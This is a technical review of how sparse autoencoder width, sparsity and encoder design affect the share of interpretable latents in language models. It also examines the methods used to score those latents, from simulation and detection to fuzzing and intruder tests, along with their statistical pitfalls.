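# How dictionary width, sparsity and encoder architecture change the share of interpretable sparse autoencoder latents

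## Background: width, sparsity and the encoders being compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, use SAEs because the raw activations are hard to read. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it represents every token by a vector of numbers, often a few thousand long. The units behind those numbers, called neurons, are often hard to interpret individually because many of them are active in several unrelated contexts, a property called polysemanticity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* suggests that one cause may be superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons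 by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They base the method on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that meaningful concepts correspond to directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can use more of these directions than it has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for many almost perpendicular directions. If both are right, an activation vector is a weighted sum of concept directions, and the task is to recover the directions and the weights.

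With more directions than dimensions, though, infinitely many sums give the same vector. Only a few of the concepts that a model can represent are relevant to any one token, so a sparse sum, with few terms, is a better guess at what the model has represented than a sum with thousands. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse, faithful and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the hypotheses turn out to be wrong or incomplete.

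### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector of length $n$. An SAE with $M$ directions, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, first encodes it:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f(x) = \sigma(z)$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is an $M \times n$ matrix of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a vector of $M$ learned biases, and $z$ holds the $M$ raw encoder outputs. The activation function $\sigma$ turns $z$ into $f(x)$, a vector with no negative entries and mostly zeros. The decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

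$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is column $i$ of the $n \times M$ matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned offset.

A latent is one of the $M$ units. It consists of a row of encoder weights, its bias and the corresponding decoder direction $d_i$. It fires on a token when $f_i(x) > 0$, with strength $f_i(x)$. The full set of latents is the dictionary. Earlier papers mostly call these units "features". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large open collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, preferred "latent" to distinguish the learned unit from the concept that the language model may represent. The distinction is useful because a latent need not correspond to any concept.

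Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss over a large sample of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity term, where $S$ grows as more latents fire or as they fire more strongly, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. Some SAEs add an auxiliary term, often to revive dead latents, which have stopped firing. No part of this loss measures whether a latent is interpretable. Researchers hope that sparse reconstruction will produce interpretable latents as a by-product, but their share in a given dictionary has to be measured experimentally.

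### Width, L0 and fidelity

Width, $M$, is the number of latents in a dictionary, including dead ones. The widths in use span about four orders of magnitude. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. The three dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents.

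Later public releases have stayed well below those maxima. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) offers widths from about 16,000 to a million for Google's Gemma 3 models, and the model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends 64,000 or 256,000 for general use. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's collection for its own models, ranges from 32,000 to 128,000. It expresses width as an expansion factor, the ratio of $M$ to $n$, which is 16 for most of the dictionaries and 64 for the widest.

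L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one token, $\mathbb{E}_x \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries of a vector. A low L0 therefore means a very sparse dictionary. Templeton and colleagues report an L0 below 300 for all three of their dictionaries, so fewer than one latent in 100,000 fires on a typical token in the widest dictionary. McDougall and colleagues train towards L0 targets between 10 and 150, and the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries have an L0 of 50 or 100. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, describes 20 to 200 as the usual range but also tests values up to 1,000.

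Some published collections change width and L0 together. For its two mixture-of-experts models (models that route each token through a few of many sub-networks), *Qwen-Scope* pairs a width of 32,000 with an L0 of 50 and a width of 128,000 with an L0 of 100. A reader who found more interpretable latents at one of these settings could not tell whether width or L0 was responsible.

Fidelity is how well $\hat{x}$ stands in for $x$. The fraction of variance unexplained compares the vectors themselves: it divides the mean reconstruction error by the error that would result from always predicting the average activation. Delta loss looks at the effect on the language model. The experimenter splices $\hat{x}$ into the running model in place of $x$ and records how much its cross-entropy loss rises, that is, how much worse it predicts the next token. Loss recovered puts the same rise on a scale:

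$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_{0} - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it. A perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an SAE that only outputs zeros scores 0%.

High percentages on this scale make an SAE look better than it is. SAEs are usually trained on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, and zeroing it damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 16-million-latent dictionary of Gao and colleagues scores 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that reconstruction spliced in predicts text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

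### ReLU with an L1 penalty, and why it shrinks activations

The original design for language models uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which replaces negative outputs by zero and passes the rest through, together with an L1 penalty:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0, z_i), \qquad S(f) = \lVert f \rVert_1 = \sum_i f_i$$

Researchers want to keep the number of firing latents low, but this number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 norm is a smooth substitute, but it penalizes how strongly a latent fires as well as whether it fires.

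A dictionary with a single latent shows the effect, which is called shrinkage. Suppose the true activation is 1 along the latent's direction. The loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is minimized at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the SAE reconstructs 1/2 when it could have reconstructed 1 exactly, and it is no sparser because the latent fires either way. Scaling the activations back up after training only partly fixes the problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the penalty can also worsen the encoder and decoder directions.

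Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction leaves $\hat{x}$ unchanged but halves the penalty. Researchers prevent this by fixing each $d_i$ at length one or, as Templeton and colleagues did, by multiplying each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of $d_i$.

ReLU has another problem even without the penalty. The encoder output for a latent is often slightly positive on tokens where the corresponding concept is absent, and ReLU lets all of these false positives through. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates this with a toy model. For a simpler example, suppose the encoder outputs for one token are 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 1.5 and −0.3.

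| Rule | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Latents firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 4 |
| ReLU, bias lowered by 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| TopK, K = 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |

In a ReLU encoder, the bias affects both whether a latent fires and how strongly. If four latents fire, two below 0.5 and two at 0.9 and 1.5, lowering the encoder bias by 0.5 silences the weak ones but also reduces the strong ones to 0.4 and 1.0. A threshold of 0.5, or a rule that keeps the two largest outputs, selects the same two latents without reducing their activations. All the newer activation rules below similarly separate which latents fire from how strongly they fire.

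### Gated and JumpReLU encoders

The gated encoder gives each job its own set of parameters:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The bracket is 1 for latents whose gate output is positive and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The left factor therefore determines which latents fire and the right factor how strongly. The training loss applies L1 only to the gate. Writing $\pi_{\text{gate}}$ for the gate's outputs before the on-off step, it is

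$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}})) \rVert_2^2$$

The on-off step passes no gradient back, so without the last term the gate would not be trained to improve reconstruction. That term penalizes the error in a reconstruction made from the gate outputs alone. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it does not update the decoder's weights.

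To save parameters, the gated encoder sets row $i$ of $W_{\text{mag}}$ to row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ multiplied by a learned factor $e^{r_i}$, so the two rows share a direction. This makes the gated encoder equivalent to a single encoder with a cut-off at $\theta_i = b_{\text{mag},i} - e^{r_i} b_{\text{gate},i}$ for latent $i$.

JumpReLU starts from that simpler form and makes the threshold a parameter in its own right:

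$$f_i(x) = z_i\,H(z_i - \theta_i), \qquad S(f) = \lVert f \rVert_0$$

$H$ is the step function, 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, and each latent has its own learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$. The penalty is now the number of latents that fire, regardless of how strongly they fire, so it causes no shrinkage.

The count brings back the gradient problem that L1 was meant to avoid. For a single token, a small change in $\theta_i$ usually changes nothing, and now and then it changes the count by one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that the average loss over many tokens does vary smoothly with the threshold, with derivative

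$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i(x) \mid z_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of encoder outputs at the threshold, and $I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\,d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$ measures how much the reconstruction would worsen if the latent stopped firing on tokens at the threshold. Training lowers the threshold when this quantity exceeds $\lambda$, the penalty for one more firing latent, and raises it when the quantity is below $\lambda$. In practice, the estimate comes from tokens whose encoder output lies within a narrow window around $\theta_i$.

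With this loss, researchers have to try several values of $\lambda$ to reach a chosen L0. McDougall and colleagues replace the count with a quadratic penalty proportional to $(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L_0^{\ast})^2$, where $L_0^{\ast}$ is the target, and add a smaller penalty on latents that fire very often. Two dictionaries labeled "JumpReLU" may therefore have been trained with different losses.

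### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK does away with the sparsity penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest encoder outputs for each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}(z), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The auxiliary term, which has a small weight $\alpha$, discourages dead latents. L0 equals $K$ by construction, so it is easy to train several dictionaries at exactly the same sparsity. Every token therefore activates $K$ latents, whether it is a full stop or part of a rare chemical name.

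BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the $B \times K$ largest outputs across a batch of $B$ tokens, so $K$ becomes the average number kept per token. Suppose a second token joins the one in the table, with outputs 0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.6 and −0.5. TopK with K = 2 would keep 0.6 and 0.3 for it. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all ten outputs, 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so the first token has three firing latents and the second has one. In one dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues examined, the number of firing latents per token ranged from one to more than 80.

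BatchTopK's training rule depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the same token could get different latents in different batches. After training, BatchTopK therefore replaces this rule with a fixed threshold $\theta$, shared by all latents. The threshold is the average, over a number of batches, of the smallest activation kept in each batch. A trained BatchTopK dictionary is, in effect, a JumpReLU dictionary with one shared threshold. Much of the difference between trained gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries lies in how training set their weights and thresholds, so a comparison of encoders has to include the training loss.

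### The nested Matryoshka loss

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the activation rule alone and change the reconstruction term. They order the latents and choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_k = M$. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary, like Russian dolls:

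$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big) \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The nested loss is meant to counter a side effect of sparsity in wide dictionaries. A latent for "comma" can also represent "punctuation mark", so one latent fires instead of two, but the general latent may then be missing from the dictionary or fail to fire on commas. With the nested loss, the earliest latents must reconstruct commas without the later, specialised ones, so training still rewards learning general concepts. The nested dictionary sizes can be fixed in advance or sampled for each batch.

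Matryoshka training changes only the loss, so it can be combined with any activation rule. The Matryoshka experiments used ReLU in a toy model and BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model. The *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries combine Matryoshka training with JumpReLU.

### From fidelity to interpretability

The gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK encoders were designed mainly to improve fidelity at a given L0. Some of the papers introducing them also include a smaller study of interpretability. The BatchTopK paper does not assess interpretability, but cites the encoder's similarity to TopK as a reason to expect comparable latents.

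That expectation may be right, but measuring fidelity cannot test it. Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide dictionary with K = 1, which could assign a latent to every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with the lowest possible L0, but a reader would learn nothing from it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient. For someone inspecting a dictionary's latents, what matters is interpretability, which has to be measured separately. One way is to draw latents at random and find the share with a meaning that a person or a judging model can state and check. The question is how that share depends on the dictionary's width, its L0 and its encoder.

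## Scoring a random sample of latents

To estimate a dictionary's interpretable-latent rate, an experimenter draws latents at random, collects text on which each one fires, asks a person or a language model to judge each latent from that text, and calculates the share that pass. The draw must be random because any large dictionary contains some latents with an obvious meaning, and hand-picked examples don't show how common they are. The remaining steps allow more choices, which affect the result.

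### Collecting text and writing descriptions

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source pipeline whose methods SAEBench and other studies have since adapted. The team first ran the language model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where and how strongly each latent fired.

This step limits which latents an experimenter can score. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% fired no more than 200 times on this text and 15% never fired. On a sample closer to the SAE's own training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on the first text. An experimenter who skips rarely firing latents therefore leaves out a larger share of the wide dictionary than of the narrow one.

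For each latent they scored, Paulo and colleagues gave 40 passages of 32 tokens each to an explainer, the language model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They marked the tokens where the latent fired and listed how strongly it fired on each. The explainer wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. A judge, also a language model, then used the description to predict where the latent fires in other passages. Wrong predictions can mean that the latent has no clear meaning, but a poor description or a weak judge can also cause them.

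### Human ratings

In some studies, people rate latents blind. They see passages on which a latent fires, without knowing which dictionary it comes from, and answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it has a clear meaning. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used such ratings for both the gated and the JumpReLU encoder. Blinding keeps a rater's hopes for a new encoder from influencing the answers, but the experimenter still has to decide whether "maybe" counts as interpretable. If 50 of 100 latents get a "yes" and 30 get a "maybe", the interpretable share is 50% or 80%, depending on that decision.

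A human rater can recognise a pattern that is hard to put into words. But a rater's "yes" is not a prediction that someone else could check, and the passages on which a latent fires don't show whether it is inactive on similar ones. Automated methods instead use predictions that can be tested and found wrong.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

OpenAI researchers introduced simulation in 2023 to score descriptions of neurons. To score a latent's description, the judge reads it and predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token in a passage. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and about 0 for a useless description. A description must be precise enough for the judge to locate the tokens where the latent fires in order to score well.

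Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring one latent on 100 passages by simulation takes about 105,000 input tokens, even if the judge predicts a whole passage at once. Detection takes 17,000. With Llama 70B as judge, scoring 100,000 latents costs about $3,600 by simulation and $588 by detection. Researchers therefore tend to simulate only a few passages per latent, usually a mix of the most strongly activating ones and random ones.

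In detection, the judge sees a description of a latent and a few shuffled passages, and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. The detection score is the share of correct answers. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages on which the latent fires, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 on which it does not, so guessing would score about 50%. Detection tests whether the description identifies the right kind of context, but the judge does not have to find the token on which the latent fires.

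Fuzzing tests a latent's description against individual tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether all the marked tokens fit the description. The latent fires on the marked tokens in only half of the passages. The judge has to recognise the right tokens but does not have to find them or estimate how strongly the latent fires.

These differences can give the same latent very different scores. The explainer described one latent as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised the marked verbs well, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in all sorts of passages. Another latent, described as responding to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could tell marked addresses from other marked text, but could not predict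 which parts of an address make the latent fire. An experimenter who used only fuzzing would count both latents as interpretable.

Detection and fuzzing scores also depend on the choice of passages where the latent does not fire. These are usually random, which makes the test easy. For example, a latent might fire on "bank" only when the word refers to a river. Few random passages contain the word at all, so the description "the word bank" would score almost perfectly even though it is wrong. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder counterexamples from latents with similar decoder directions. Harder counterexamples matter more for wide dictionaries, whose latents tend to be more specific. Random passages are also a poor test of sensitivity, which is whether the latent fires on most of the text that fits its description.

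A latent can also have a clear effect on the model's output even when the text that activates it has no clear pattern. Paulo and colleagues found one that made Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, although its detection score was only 0.6. They propose intervention scoring for such cases, which amplifies the latent while the model generates text and measures how much the resulting text raises the probability that a judge assigns to the latent's description. Latents with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. A rate based only on the text that activates latents will therefore miss some that are interpretable by their effects.

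### Tests without written descriptions

All the automated methods so far require someone to put a latent's meaning into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025) argue in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that this is unnecessary. They call a latent interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so distinguish passages that activate it from passages that do not.

Their main test is intruder detection. The judge sees five 32-token passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to find the fifth, the intruder. The four come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, while the intruder comes from passages that activate other latents. Markers highlight the firing tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder, so the judge can't identify the intruder by a lack of markers. A latent's score is the judge's accuracy over many such sets,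 and guessing would give 20%.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from four TopK SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. They averaged 65% accuracy overall and 78% on the strongest activations. For many of the latents, they could evidently see what the activating examples had in common without first writing a description.

Intruder detection avoids errors from the explainer, but it does not produce a description that the experimenter can use or check. It can also miss that a latent's meaning changes with activation strength. Each test compares passages from only one part of the latent's activation range, so a latent that fires strongly on legal terms and weakly on commas could score well at both strengths.

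Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that needs less compute, using a small embedding model to turn each passage into a vector. The test measures whether the vectors for passages that activate the latent are closer to one another than to the vectors for other passages. It worked poorly except on the strongest activations, probably because each vector represents the whole passage and depends little on the tokens where the latent fires.

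### Agreement with human judgements

To check automated scores against human judgment, Paulo and colleagues asked raters how well 81 descriptions matched a total of 700 passages. The raters used a four-point scale, from "not related" to a full description of the firing tokens. Paulo and Belrose compared their own accuracy at intruder detection with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the same latents. Both studies report Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and reach 1 when two judges put the latents in the same order.

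| Method | The judge's task | Score from guessing | Correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | about 0 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Pick out passages in which the latent fires | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Check whether marked tokens fit the description | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Intruder detection | Find the passage in which the latent does not fire | 0.2 | 0.85 |

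The high figure for intruder detection is partly due to the design, since people and the model did exactly the same task. The Pearson correlation with the human intruder scores was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Fuzzing matched human judgments more closely than detection did in both studies.

The two human judges did not agree perfectly with each other either. On a smaller set of 40 latents, with only three to five tests each, their scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's.

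Scores also depend on the judge. When Paulo and colleagues replaced the 70B Llama judge with an 8B version, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70, twice the difference they found between dictionaries of 16,000 and 131,000 latents. In the intruder test, people mostly scored higher than Claude on the same latents. A model can therefore rank latents much as people do but pass a different share of them at the same threshold. Scores from studies with different judges are not comparable, even if the studies all report "detection" scores.

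### A mean score is not a rate

Most studies report the mean of the scores. With $n$ latents and a score $s_i$ for each, the mean and the interpretable-latent rate at pass mark $t$ are

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad R(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s_i \ge t]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The mean depends on every score, but the rate depends only on which side of the pass mark each score falls. Take two invented dictionaries, each with a sample of ten latents:

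| Dictionary | Detection scores | Mean | Rate at 0.7 | Rate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | five at 0.95, five at 0.55 | 0.75 | 50% | 50% |
| B | eight at 0.80, two at 0.55 | 0.75 | 80% | 0% |

Dictionaries A and B have the same mean score, but B looks much better with a pass mark of 0.7, and A looks much better with a pass mark of 0.9. Someone who wants a rough map of the model's concepts might choose B, while someone who needs a few latents to behave exactly as described would choose A.

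The choice of pass mark makes a large difference in real data too. In the human intruder test of Paulo and Belrose, a third of the latents scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%, so the rate is about 33% with a mark of 80% and about 86% with a mark of 30%. Paulo and Belrose avoid a single mark by sorting latents into five bins. Latents at or below 20%, the accuracy of guessing, count as uninterpretable, and the other bins range from low to very high interpretability. To compare two dictionaries, an experimenter can similarly plot $R(t)$ for every $t$. If one dictionary's curve is above the other's throughout, the pass mark does not affect the ranking.

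### How SAEBench scores a latent

Many comparisons between dictionaries use the automated interpretability score of Karvonen and colleagues. The protocol samples 1,000 latents that are not dead and records their activations on 2 million tokens of text, split into passages of 128 tokens. OpenAI's gpt4o-mini then writes a description of each latent from the passages with the strongest activations and from others drawn with probability proportional to their activation.

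The test set for each latent has 14 new passages in shuffled order. Ten are random, two are among the most strongly activating, and two are importance-weighted, which again means that stronger activations have a higher chance of selection. The judge, also gpt4o-mini, sees the description and decides which passages activate the latent. *SAEBench* then reports accuracy. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which uses the same score, writes it as a formula. For 14 passages it is

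$$s = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{m=1}^{14} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

where $y_m$ is 1 if the latent fires in passage $m$ and 0 if it does not, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's answer. The paper calls this the average precision of the judge's predictions, but the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

The test set is unbalanced, which makes the scores look high. Suppose that none of the ten random passages activates the latent:

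| The judge's answers | Correct out of 14 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to every passage | 4 | 29% |
| "No" to every passage | 10 | 71% |
| "Yes" only to the two strongest | 12 | 86% |
| "Yes" to all four activating passages | 14 | 100% |

A judge who ignores the description and always answers "no" scores 71%. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from 71% to 100%, and a difference of two percentage points between dictionaries covers about 7% of it. One remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on non-activating passages. Always answering "no" scores 50% on this measure.

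The 71% baseline also depends on how often the latent fires. If a latent fired on 1% of tokens, each independently, it would fire in 72% of 128-token passages. About seven of the ten random passages would then activate it, and always answering "no" would score only about 20%. Real firings cluster, so the actual drop is smaller. The average firing frequency in a dictionary is L0 divided by width, so changing either one also changes the score an uninformed judge would get.

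Fourteen passages are also few for deciding whether a latent passes. Scores can only be multiples of 1/14, so every pass mark from 0.79 to 0.85 requires 12 correct answers. A latent on which the judge would be right 80% of the time in the long run gets 12 or more in about 45% of test sets. Over 1,000 latents, these chance errors largely cancel out in the mean score but not in the share that pass, because more latents cross the mark in one direction than in the other. The protocol is therefore better suited to comparing means than to counting interpretable latents.

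### How strong activations hide weak ones

The *SAEBench* table also shows that the score can overlook weak activations. If the judge recognises only the two strongest passages, the latent still scores 86%, above a threshold of 0.8. The importance-weighted passages also lean towards strong activations. A latent could therefore pass even if no one could explain most of the cases in which it fires.

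Weak activations are harder to interpret. In the intruder test, accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest tenth of activations than on the weakest, although it stayed well above guessing throughout. Paulo and Belrose also found that the latents with the highest overall scores kept an accuracy above 75% even on their weak activations, while accuracy on the others fell more sharply. Testing only strong activations would make this difference harder to see.

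In a variation of the test, all five passages came from a single latent, four from one tenth of its activation range and the intruder from another. If a latent had the same meaning at every strength, the judge should do no better than chance, which is 20%. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when the four passages came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest. So weak activations often look different from strong ones, although for some latents this may only reflect how strongly a concept is present.

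The same problem affects the descriptions. Given only the passages that activated one latent most strongly, the explainer described the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. When it was given passages from the whole activation range, it wrote a broader description that included "buff" and the television character Buffy. Paulo and colleagues tested both descriptions on the whole range, and the narrow one had a detection score of 0.74 and the broad one 0.93. The narrow description could have scored well if they had tested it only on the passages with the strongest activations.

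Across the 500 or so latents in this experiment, sampling passages from the whole activation range did slightly better than using only the strongest ones, with a median detection score of 0.74 against 0.72. Broader sampling can still produce a worse description of a particular latent. For one related to food and leftovers, the strongest passages led to a clear description with a detection score of 0.89, while passages from the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

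In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported that simulation scores were significantly lower on random text fragments than on a mix of strongest-activating and random fragments, although the SAE latents still did better than the baselines. The paper adds that random fragments probably put sparse latents at a disadvantage because these latents rarely fire in them. The detection tests of Paulo and colleagues avoid that disadvantage and still cover weak activations by drawing equal numbers of passages from each tenth of the activation range.

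### Trained and randomly initialised models

Even a latent that scores high on a careful test of where it fires may not represent a concept that the language model learned, which is what interpretability researchers usually hope to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores depend on such learning by training SAEs on untrained models.

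Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models and three kinds of random ones. The first kind had the weights from before training. For the second, they replaced the trained weights in each matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. They made the third kind the same way, but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output. As a control, they also ran the trained model on meaningless input, with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token.

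For each model, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, with an expansion factor of 64 and an L0 of 32. They drew 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing with Llama 3.1 70B. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 if the judge guesses.

In Pythia 6.9B, the results for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection results followed a similar pattern. The trained and random models still had similar results when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text, and when they varied the expansion factor from 16 to 128 and L0 from 16 to 32 on a smaller Pythia model.

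This may be because an untrained model still gives each word a consistent vector, and its random layers apparently preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find the word again. In the untrained 6.9B model, for example, one latent fires on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". A latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers may make the activations sparser. Experiments with small artificial networks gave some support to both explanations, but did not show which matters more for language models.

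The smallest models were an exception to the overlap, with latents from random networks scoring noticeably lower than latents from trained ones. Heap and colleagues note that this agrees with a 2023 Anthropic study, in which automated scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

A second difference concerns the variety of tokens on which a latent fires. Heap and colleagues measured it as the entropy

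$$H = -\sum_{t} p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest passages. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low. Only the trained models produced latents with both high entropy and high scores, which fire on many different tokens for a reason that the judge could predict. The average score conceals this difference.

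On Pythia 1B, SAEs with an expansion factor of 2 and an L0 of 4 were 32 times narrower and eight times sparser than the standard ones. Their fidelity was much lower, but their interpretability scores were similar. Because width and sparsity changed together, opposite effects could have cancelled out, and 100 latents per SAE are too few to reveal small differences. Still, a mean score that hardly changes between such different dictionaries does not distinguish SAEs very well.

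### Partly random autoencoders

A complementary test keeps the trained language model and makes the SAE random, and the result depends on how much of the SAE is random. Paulo and colleagues found that an untrained TopK SAE had a median detection score of 0.54, barely above guessing, compared with 0.74 for their trained dictionary of 131,000 latents. The JumpReLU paper includes a similar baseline. Researchers can therefore use automated scores to distinguish a trained SAE from random directions.

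Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs while keeping some of the weights at or near their random starting values. In the frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions never change. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

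Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of 73,728 latents with an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B. For 200 live latents from each dictionary, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and then classified 100 passages, half of which activated the latent. This even split avoids the imbalance in *SAEBench*, so guessing would score 0.50. The mean score was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score does not guarantee that an SAE has learned meaningful directions. They describe this as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs.

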